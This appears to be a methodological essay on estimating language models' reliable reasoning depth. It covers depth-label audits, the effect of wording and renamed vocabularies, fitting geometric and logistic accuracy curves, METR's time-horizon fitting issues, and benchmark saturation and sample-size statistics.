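There is also some evidence that optional steps don't make problems easier for models. Among FLD×2 problems of similar stated depth and proof size, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did better when every step was mandatory and worse when the solver could combine the premises in several orders. Juran and colleagues found no such effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

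### Wording that makes a problem harder

Two problems can require the same steps and still differ a lot in difficulty. Juran and colleagues gave 763 FLD×2 problems to gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both at low reasoning effort. All the problems had a definite answer, and in nearly all their errors the models replied that the premises didn't settle the matter.

Errors became more common as the stated depth increased, but longer proofs also more often use a universal fact, meaning a statement about everything of a given kind. Gpt-oss-120b got 44% of the problems with such a fact right, and 77% of the others. Even among problems of the same stated depth, its accuracy was 20 to 40 percentage points lower on those with a universal fact.

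Part of the reason is FLD×2's odd English, which usually words universal facts with "some" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". The models often took this to be about one particular man, a reasonable reading.

Juran and colleagues therefore took 161 problems and changed only the quantifier, for example from "something" to "everything". Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The uncertainty intervals for these gains are 0 to 13 points and −1 to 11 points, so the effect is probably real but not certain. The gain is much smaller than the 20 to 40 points that gpt-oss-120b loses with universal facts, so the wording can explain only part of that loss.

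Renaming has had a much larger effect. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the meaningful names replaced. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty replacement vocabularies. In one, the four actions are attack, succumb, overcome and feast, while another uses strings such as "tltezi" and "jchntg". The audit confirmed that the renamed problems have the same plan lengths, the same mandatory actions and the same number of plans. Models released before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, got up to 62.6% of the original problems correct but less than 5% of the renamed ones.

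Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model from Alibaba, produced a valid plan for 67.5% of the problems with the ordinary names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. As more names were replaced, the model more often wrote malformed actions or actions that weren't possible at that point, but it never refused to try. Plan length didn't change, so it can't have caused the drop, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain with only 40 problems.

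Replacing ordinary names with random strings affects newer models less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, first with ordinary names and then with random strings.

| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
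| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |

Using the same wording for every model doesn't remove the effect of wording on a trend. From DeepSeek-R1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of solved tasks rises by 56% with ordinary names and by 148% with random ones. Both versions require the same steps, so some of the faster growth on renamed tasks comes from models getting better at working with meaningless names.

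Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Its performance might have dropped more with a lower limit. In four of the eight domains, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the original puzzle from the structure alone. Recognition can't fully explain why the drop was small, because the model lost only seven tasks in total in the other four domains.

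### Checks to run before plotting accuracy against depth

Checking the depth label starts with how it was assigned, including to statements that have no proof. Clark and colleagues give these statements a depth, whereas Tafjord and colleagues give them none in their newer analyses. In those analyses, the depth-5 test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth and another 8,000 that are unprovable. A statement without a proof has no required steps, so provable and unprovable statements belong on separate curves.

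The next step is to measure a sample, and a few hundred problems from each depth should be enough. The deepest level matters most. This involves writing down the rules, confirming that they reproduce the dataset's answers, and reporting the share of problems the rules can't handle. Finding the mandatory steps takes only one test for each step of a single proof, and Juran and colleagues have published their code. Listing every proof is much slower, and their program hit its limit on 46% of the ZebraLogic cells.

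If it isn't clear which rules to use, an evaluator can delete premises one at a time and use a solver to check whether the answer still follows. This takes little effort and catches chains like those in ProverQA, but it can't show that every step is necessary.

If the smallest proof is often shorter than the label indicates, you can either drop the problems with shortcuts or relabel them. I would relabel them with the depth of the shallowest proof, since it measures how many steps a solver has to chain in sequence and depends least on how finely the rules divide those steps. Relabelling may leave a narrower range of depths than expected. For example, FLD×2 problems with stated depths of 3, 4 and 5 have shallowest proofs of nearly the same depth.

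Another useful check is to try a few rules that involve no reasoning, such as answering False to every negated statement or looking up the last mention of an object. If one of them scores well at every depth, a model could be accurate at depth 5 without doing five steps of reasoning.

Finally, evaluators should look for other things that increase with depth, such as the number of premises or universal facts, and include them when modelling accuracy. They should then reword a sample of problems or change the names in it, without changing the logic, and run both versions on the oldest and newest models in the trend. Both versions should run on the same day, because Juran and colleagues found that replies to identical prompts differed between days by as much as their rewording effect.

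## Estimating one model's reliable depth from its accuracy curve

Once the depth labels are sound, an analyst can plot a model's accuracy at each depth and find where it crosses 50%. If the test has plenty of problems on both sides of the crossing, almost any smooth curve fitted to the data will put the crossing in about the same place. The choice of curve matters when the model still scores well above 50% on the deepest problems, as strong models usually do.

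### Two curves

The simplest curve comes from three assumptions: the model gets every step right with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the model never recovers from a mistake. Accuracy at depth *d* is then *p* to the power *d*. This is called geometric decay, and setting it equal to 0.5 gives the depth horizon:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

When *p* is close to 1, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. Sinha and colleagues derive this formula but present it as an illustration, because their experiments contradict its assumptions. An analyst fits the curve by choosing the *p* that makes the observed numbers of right answers most likely.

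The other common choice is a logistic curve in the logarithm of depth. METR uses it for time horizons, with task length in place of depth:

$$\text{accuracy}(d) = \frac{1}{1 + (d/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here β is the slope. The odds of failure are (*d*/*H*) to the power β, so doubling the depth doubles those odds if the slope is 1 and quadruples them if it is 2. The geometric curve has no adjustable slope, so the depth at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is always about a third of the 50% horizon. With the logistic curve, that depth can be anywhere below the 50% horizon, depending on β.

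An analyst needs accuracy at two or more depths to estimate both the horizon and the slope. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR assumed that benchmarks publishing only an overall score had the average slope of its own tasks. At that slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (β ≈ 0.87 in the formula above). An analyst would have to make the same kind of assumption for a deduction benchmark that reports only one average over all depths.

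### Guessing and wrong answer keys

On a true/false test, a model that has lost the thread still gets about half the questions right. The geometric curve becomes

$$\text{accuracy}(d) = 0.5 + 0.5\,p^{d}$$

which equals 75% at the horizon. Leaving out this floor can cause a large error. If *p* is 0.9, the horizon is 6.6 steps and accuracy at depth 20 is 56%. An analyst who fitted plain *p* to the power *d* to that 56% would get a horizon of 24.

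The formula also assumes that a failing model guesses evenly, but some don't. For example, the RuleTaker model trained only on lookups scored far below 50% on deep questions. It helps to check a model's answers at the depths where it fails before setting the floor at 50%.

Wrong answer keys lower the top of the curve. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a perfect reasoner scores 1 − *e*. On a true/false test a wrong key also turns some wrong answers into right ones, and the combined formula is

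$$\text{accuracy}(d) = 0.5 + (0.5 - e)\,p^{d}$$

Checking a sample of problems for wrong answer keys is a safer way to estimate *e* than fitting it to the curve, because on a shallow test raising *e* slightly has nearly the same effect as lowering *p* slightly. Very easy questions also help separate the two. Under geometric decay, a strong model makes about a fifth as many mistakes at depth 1 as at depth 5, whereas wrong keys lower its score by about the same amount at both depths unless the deeper problems have more of them.

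### Strong models on a five-step test

The table applies the geometric curve to three models on a test without guessing.

| Per-step reliability | Accuracy at depth 5 | Accuracy at depth 100 | Depth horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90.4% | 13.3% | 34 |
| 0.995 | 97.5% | 60.6% | 138 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 693 |

From the second model to the third, the horizon grows fivefold. Accuracy rises by two points at depth 5 and by 30 points at depth 100.

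Errors in the answer key can easily hide a difference of two percentage points. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a flawless model scores 99% at depth 5, and taking that score at face value gives a horizon of about 345 steps. The models with horizons of 138 and 693 steps would appear to have horizons of about 99 and 230, so the fivefold gain would look only slightly more than twofold.

Sampling error is as much of a problem. Suppose a model gets 199 of 200 depth-5 questions right. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 97.2% to 99.99%, which corresponds to horizons between 124 and 27,000 steps. If it gets all 200 right, the geometric curve gives a lower limit of about 230 steps and no upper limit.

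Even that lower limit depends on the curve. Without the curve, the 200 right answers show only that the horizon is above 5. Such a result is right-censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. We know the patient lived at least that long, but we can't tell from the patient's record how much longer.

### How far off an extrapolated horizon can be

ProLong, the Prolog test from earlier sections, shows how far off extrapolation can be. The average accuracy of its four open-weight models fell from 97.8% at depth 4 to 69.8% at depth 10, crossing the 75% threshold at a depth of about 9. If ProLong had stopped at depth 4, the geometric formula with its guessing floor would have given a horizon of 62.

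The per-step reliability implied by these averages falls from 0.989 at depth 4 to 0.912 at depth 10. Averaging over four unequal models can't explain the drop. If each model had its own constant *p*, the weaker ones would fail first and average accuracy would decline more slowly than a single geometric curve, but it declines much faster. ProLong's prompts get longer with depth, which may be part of the reason.

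A logistic curve with a slope of about 4 passes close to the averages at depths 4, 6 and 10. That is much steeper than METR's 0.87, so an analyst can't assume that a slope from another kind of test will fit. The next table compares curves that all pass through a single result, 97.5% at depth 5. The last row uses a Weibull curve, a version of geometric decay in which the risk of failure can rise or fall with depth, and the shape parameter of 0.6 makes it fall.

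| Curve through 97.5% at depth 5 | Depth horizon |
|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 4 (as in ProLong) | 13 |
| Geometric | 138 |
| Logistic, slope 0.87 (METR's average) | about 350 |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | about 1,260 |

All four fit the result perfectly. The hundredfold range comes entirely from the assumptions about depths that nobody has tested.

### A benchmark that varies only the depth

The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark avoids most of this guesswork by testing depths from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. Chapra and colleagues built three tasks for it. In the first, the model tracks a 3×3 grid through rotations, shifts and corner swaps. In the second, it tracks seven variables that must always hold different digits. The third is the puzzle about alliances and rivalries among ten agents. Five models attempted 40 problems at each depth of each task, for 6,000 attempts in total. All five models are now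 old, the strongest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none is a specialised reasoning model.

Chapra and colleagues fitted one *p* for each model and task. Claude's was 0.987 on the variables task, 0.929 on the grid task and 0.863 on the alliances task, which gives horizons of about 53, 9 and 4.7 steps. One model can evidently have very different horizons on tasks of the same nominal depth.

Claude's fitted horizon of 4.7 is uncertain because the shallowest problems had five steps. Claude got 35% of those right, compared with the 48% that the fitted curve predicts. The data therefore show only that its horizon is below 5, and the depth-5 result alone would put it at 3.3. The fitted value is higher because Claude also got 11 of the 360 deeper problems right, more than the curve predicts, which raises the estimate of *p*. On the variables, Claude stayed above 50% at every depth tested, so its horizon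 of 53 lies just past the end of the test.

The geometric curve fits some models well, including Claude on the variable problems. The paper reports that the curve explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the first two tasks, but this can't be true of every model. DeepSeek's chat model got 37.5% of the variable problems right at depth 5 and 52.5% at depth 20, where the curve predicts 79% and 40%. A horizontal line at the model's average accuracy would fit its ten results better than the curve does. The model's calculated horizon is 15 steps, although it scored below 50% at depths 5, 10 and 15.

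The benchmark also compares each step that a model writes with the correct one. In 14.5% of all right answers, at least one step was wrong. For Claude, the share was 8% on the variables and 56% on the alliances. Three people checked samples of the automatic step comparison and agreed closely with it. A further check of 20 right answers with wrong steps on the alliances found none that used a different but valid route. A horizon based on final answers therefore overstates models' reliable depth most on the tasks that are hardest for them.

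The prompt's wording also affects accuracy. At depth 15, Claude solved none of 20 alliance problems with the standard prompt, but 20% with a prompt that labelled each agent's position.

### Does every step carry the same risk?

If *p* were constant, the geometric curve would be safe to extrapolate. Several experiments have tested that assumption more directly than a single accuracy curve can.

In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that models without written reasoning became less accurate as the task went on. They edited the conversation history to find out why. When the history had no mistakes, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the worse the models did on the next total. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this weakness, so it may matter less for current models than for the older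 ones at the start of a trend.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) found that steps can also get harder merely because the task is longer. Each problem was a chain of small calculations, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. With a constant *p*, about 76% of runs would get all 48 steps right, but only 72% got even the first 24 right. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48.

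The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. Zhao's longer prompts added only 144 tokens, far fewer than ProLong adds. Deep problems usually have more premises, so I expect a similar effect in many deduction tests.

Steps can also differ in difficulty, and an average *p* would hide a step that the model consistently gets wrong. *LEAD* (2026) reports that one such step leaves the model with almost no chance of completing the task, even if it is highly competent at the others and takes a majority vote over several attempts.

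The evidence is mixed for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues from 23,392 attempts by ten models that reliability falls faster than geometric decay predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, compared with the 33.0% that geometric decay predicts. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, then rose slightly on the longest tasks. This doesn't refute the argument, because an average over unequal models declines more slowly than the individual curves, but it doesn't look like a general collapse in reliability either.

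Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, found moderate support for simple exponential decay, the continuous version of the geometric curve. They used 50 online mathematics and programming puzzles and measured each puzzle's length by how long the fastest human solvers took. The curve explained a median of 92% of the variation between groups of puzzles, but we should expect a high figure because grouping removes much of the scatter among puzzles of similar length.

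### A falling failure rate that may not be there

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the same curve for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, its 50% time horizon is a half-life. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Weibull curves fitted to METR's data had shape parameters below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, which suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task.

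Zhao points out that the accuracy curve can't establish this. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing at each step on half of the problems and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. By step 21, most of the surviving attempts are on the easier problems, and the failure rate among survivors is about 2.2%. The risk appears to fall even though it is constant within each problem. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from such a mixture.

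Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If each problem has its own constant failure rate at each step, two runs of a ten-step problem carry the same total risk as one run of a twenty-step problem, so the share of ten-step problems that a model solves in *both* of two runs should equal the share of twenty-step problems that it solves in one. If the ten-step share is higher, this suggests that the risk rises with depth. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of falling risk, and some evidence of rising risk in the strongest models.

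The comparison assumes that the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task, but Zhao's experiment shows that this can be false. A depth test could check this assumption by recording whether the model is still correct at, say, step 10 in problems of several lengths. This is easy to do when a program generates the chains step by step.

### What METR's fits show about the end of a test

METR has documented the difficulties of fitting a curve near a test's upper limit in more detail than anyone else. In March 2026, its task suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon at the time, about 12 hours, and relatively few tasks were longer than that.

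In a note that month, METR replaced the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If the model fails a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9%, that one failure counts about as much in the fit as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. The fit flattens the curve to accommodate it. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are no tasks over 30 hours on which failures would pull it back down. Failures on easy tasks lower the 80% horizon, however, and removing them nearly doubled it, to more than two hours.

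Careless slips at depth 1 can do the same to a depth horizon. A geometric curve has no slope to adjust, though, so extra failures can only lower *p*, which shortens the horizon. If removing the easiest problems changes a horizon much, the estimate depends more on the curve than on the model's performance near the crossing.

The same note describes a mistake that METR had just corrected. Its fitting program penalised steep slopes (a form of regularisation), which made all the curves a little too flat. Fixing this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. A small error in method can therefore change the shape of a trend as well as its level, because it has the most effect on models near the test's upper limit.

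METR also tried about ten alternative curves. The table shows some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures in the second, third and fourth rows are approximate, calculated from METR's percentages.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 12 h |
| Maximum success rate of 99.5% | about 11 h |
| Weibull curve | about 11 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
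| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |

The version with one slope for all models best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. This makes sense because a model that solves most of a test has too few hard tasks left to determine its own slope, while a shared slope also draws on models whose whole curve is visible. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this advantage and got better results by letting the shared curve bend. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

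A depth test can have a flat stretch like this if its labels are poor. With FLD×2's labels, for instance, a horizon that moved from 3 to 5 would mean very little progress.

Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. METR traced most of the drop to a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* gives an earlier example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its fitted horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours.

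### Noisy labels

The last row of the table covers errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which makes strong models' horizons too long.

METR tried to correct for this with SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The correction reduced the horizon by 36%, but this estimate is very uncertain. Treating every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours long had a smaller effect, 10–15% for recent models. With one slope for all models, the SIMEX correction was only 6%, which is another argument for sharing the slope.

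Depth is easier to label accurately than human time, because a program can find a problem's shallowest proof, whereas nobody can look up how long a task really takes. Relabelling the problems as the previous section describes removes much of the labelling error, but it remains uncertain which inference rules a model uses.

Noisy task lengths also weaken the evidence against a constant risk of failure. Constant risk would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because noisy task lengths and the old regularisation penalty both make estimated 80% horizons too short.

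The problem is much worse at higher success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

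### Recording the estimate

If a model's accuracy clearly drops through 50% within the test, I would fit both curves and report the crossing from whichever better predicts held-out problems. If the two crossings differ by much, the test probably has too few problems near them, and adding more there will help more than finding a better curve. An analyst can also estimate accuracy at each depth using only results from nearby depths. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* did this with METR's data and got somewhat wider confidence intervals, because this method leaves out the results far from the crossing that the logistic curve uses.

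Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, keeping all of a model's runs on each problem together. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Eight attempts at one problem therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight problems. Problems that share a theory or template should also be resampled as a group.

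If the model is still above 50% accuracy at the deepest level tested, the dataset should record its horizon as above that level (for example, "above 20"), with the number of problems and the accuracy at that depth. An extrapolated figure can go beside this entry if the analyst names the curve used and shows how the figure changes under a different one. It shouldn't replace the censored value, because anyone fitting the trend later couldn't tell it from a measured horizon.

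## Deciding whether a test can still tell the best models apart

If every new model solves a test's deepest problems, each model's horizon can only be recorded as "above the ceiling," which adds little to a trend. Models may also score similarly because they are all stuck at the same point or because the test has too few problems to reveal a real difference. The remedy depends on the cause, because adding problems of the same depth won't help if every model can already solve them.

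### Saturation, stagnation and the index

Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when the top models are statistically tied near its apparent ceiling, and stagnated when they are tied well below it. Neither definition depends on human performance, because models can all beat people and still differ from one another. A stagnated test may become useful again. In their conference slides, they cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that began to separate models again after a breakthrough in how developers built the models.

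Their saturation index compares the best score on a test, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. The first step is to estimate how large a gap chance could produce, which is the standard error of the difference:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here *n*<sub>eff</sub> is a discounted sample size, by default the square root of the number of items. Dividing the observed gap by this standard error gives *R*, and the index is

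$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high, at least 0.9 very high, and below 0.01 very low.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the best model scores 97% and the fifth best scores 95%. The result depends almost entirely on the discount.

| Sample size in the formula | Standard error | *R* | Index | Category |
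|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no discount) | 0.9 points | 2.29 | 0.005 | Very low |
| 31.6 (square root, the default) | 4.9 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | High |
| 1 (test size ignored) | 27.7 points | 0.07 | 0.99 | Very high |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of items because their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full number would make the largest tests look unsaturated almost automatically. This is a reasonable way to put very different tests on one scale, but it has no basis in sampling theory, where a thousand independent items give a thousand items' worth of information.

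Using the full number doesn't fix the index. If five equally good models made their mistakes independently, the highest score would exceed the lowest by about 1.6 standard errors on average, purely by chance. That gap gives an index of 0.07, so a test that could not separate the models at all would typically fall in the "low" category.

When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the default to the full sample size, only 11 of their 60 tests stayed in the same category. The order of the tests changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index can therefore help pick which of several tests to worry about first, but it can't settle whether a particular test can still tell the best models apart.

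The index also doesn't check whether the top scores are close to the maximum possible score, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, gets an index of 0.92 with a top score of 99.2%. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of questions, gets a higher index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79% and it has stagnated by the paper's own definition.

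Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted tests by subject and found that the highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing tests levelled off well below the maximum. He suggests that a writing prompt leaves out some of what makes an answer good, such as the reader's taste. Missing information of this kind can't explain a plateau on a deduction test, where the premises and rules determine the answer. If the best models all level off at 80% on such a test, an analyst should check for wrong answer keys, a tight token limit or a kind of step that every model gets wrong.

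### What 60 tests show about durability

Of the 60 text-based tests in the study, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 rated very high. The sample is mainly tests that developers report often, and it doesn't include RuleTaker or ProofWriter.

When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this age trend is not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Leakage and ordinary progress could also contribute, since today's models are much stronger than those the designers of older tests had in mind.

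Part of the effect of test size comes from the formula itself. With top scores of 97% and 95%, the default index is 0.95 for a test of 100 items, 0.85 for 1,000 and 0.59 for 10,000. Larger tests do distinguish models better, but the regression isn't independent evidence for that.

The study found no clear protection from keeping test questions private, but only four of its 60 tests were private. With about half of all tests saturated, four tests picked at random would all be unsaturated about 7% of the time, so even if none of the private tests had saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. The slides call it a myth that private test sets prevent saturation, but four tests are too few to support that claim.

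Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no noticeable difference either. Avoiding templates also made no noticeable difference, though only 14 of the 60 tests compared used them. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Fully synthetic tests had low saturation, but most are too new to know whether it will last.

Most deduction tests are both templated and synthetic, so these results give no strong reason to avoid either. The study didn't record how hard each test's hardest items were or whether its designers could add harder ones, so we can learn little from it about a test's difficulty limit, which matters most here.

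### How many problems each depth needs

To find out whether a test can still separate two particular models, an analyst can calculate how many problems that would take. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula. If each model answers every problem once and their mistakes are unrelated, it reduces to

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

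where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' true accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 97% and 99%, the result is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0291 + 0.0099)}{0.02^2} \approx 765$$

That is 765 problems at one depth, and a test with ten depths would need 7,650 to make the same comparison at each.

Fewer problems are needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that when two models take the same test, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. In the most favourable case, the stronger model solves everything the weaker one solves and they disagree on 2% of problems, so about 390 problems are enough.

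Few deduction tests have that many. ProLong has 200 problems at its deepest level, which would reveal a difference between 97% and 99% less than a third of the time. RuleTaker's 2,003 depth-5 questions would be enough if they were independent, but many of them share a theory. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. Making up for that would take nine times as many questions.

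*PolyRoute* (2026), a test of routing decisions in twelve languages, applies this reasoning to its leaderboard. Its top five systems disagree on 3.6% of 322 items, so the smallest difference it can reliably detect among them is 3.6 points. The largest gap between them is 2.8 points, too small for the test to rank them reliably. Each language has only about 26 items, and if two systems disagreed on a quarter of them, they would need to be 34 points apart for the test to reliably detect a difference. The paper therefore doesn't rank systems by language. Comparing models at a depth level with 26 problems calls for the same caution.

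*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses simulated data to show that small samples also make ordinary error bars unreliable. The usual formula gives a model with a perfect score an error bar of zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 200 correct answers out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from about 98% to 100%.

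Using deeper problems can reduce the required number far more than any statistical refinement. The next table compares two models that score 97% and 99% at depth 5, assuming that their accuracy follows the geometric curve from the previous section.

| Depth | Weaker model | Stronger model | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.0% | 99.0% | about 765 |
| 20 | 88.5% | 96.1% | about 190 |
| 50 | 73.7% | 90.4% | about 80 |
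| 100 | 54.4% | 81.8% | about 40 |

Real curves may fall faster than this, which would move the best depth for comparing the models closer to 5. But for models this strong, forty problems at the right depth can distinguish them better than several hundred at a depth where they get nearly everything right.

The same thing happens on tests without depth labels. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave twelve models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 of them correctly and none answered another 5 correctly, so more than a third of the questions didn't separate any pair of models.

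In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) express this as a mathematical model in which an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems. They argue that tests therefore become more expensive to maintain, since only a few experts can write items hard enough. A program that generates deduction problems avoids much of that expense. It can also stop producing easy problems that no longer distinguish between models, except for the few needed to detect careless slips, since such slips can distort a fitted curve.

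### When developers stop reporting a test

Developers often drop a test from their reports before analysts have finished using it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collects the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for their own models on 52 tests up to August 2025. At least one developer had reached 80% on 27 of the tests. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024.

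An 80% threshold is a crude measure of saturation. LiveBench, at about 79%, would count as unsolved even though its top models are almost tied, while a test with a best score of 85% might still separate the top models well. Deveci and Ataman noticed in the reports that once a developer's models did well on a test, the developer used it less often or not at all for later releases. This pattern is more useful than the threshold for tracking a trend.

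This makes sense for the developer, but an analyst needs a continuous series of scores, and neither the old test nor its replacement has scores for both old and new models. Agarwal and Jain (2026) report in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* that, by August 2026, none of the four leading models they examined had a published score on MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval or MBPP. All four were once standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming.

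The missing scores can even make progress appear to reverse. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model in Agarwal and Jain's comparison, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, below the 99.2% that OpenAI's o3 had already reached in 2025. A plot of the best newly reported scores would show a slight decline because it would not include the strongest new models.

Agarwal and Jain note that developers may leave out a test score because of cost or because it doesn't suit their marketing, so a missing score doesn't prove that the test is saturated. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in their comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, yet Anthropic published no results for three of the other coding tests. Akhtar and colleagues mention that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified for another reason, after finding that its checks rejected some correct solutions and that scores increasingly reflected what models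 had seen in training.

Selective reporting would be worse if developers mainly published the tests that flattered their models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked for this by estimating models' abilities twice, once from nine tests that leading developers had reported and once from ten that they had not. The difference was not statistically significant (average p = 0.22). This gives no evidence of a large bias, though a comparison of nineteen tests could easily miss a modest one.

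Developers' reports would be of little use for measuring a depth trend even if they were complete. Deveci and Ataman list only one of the 52 tests under commonsense and logical reasoning: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. An analyst will therefore usually have to run the models.

Running more models through the same procedure can also repair a broken series of results. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, closed in March 2025. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) then ran about 2,400 more models through its procedure for *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, including many released after the closure. Closed models can be tested this way only while the developer still offers them, so it is safer to test each one soon after its release. It is also safer to test it at every available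 depth, including those at which it will probably fail, because those results may be needed to compare it with later models.

### Saturation as a sign of mastery

A test can saturate without being faulty. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid and the top models converge near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. A depth-5 test that every leading model passes could be good evidence that they can all chain five steps of that kind, though it can't show which of them can chain fifty.

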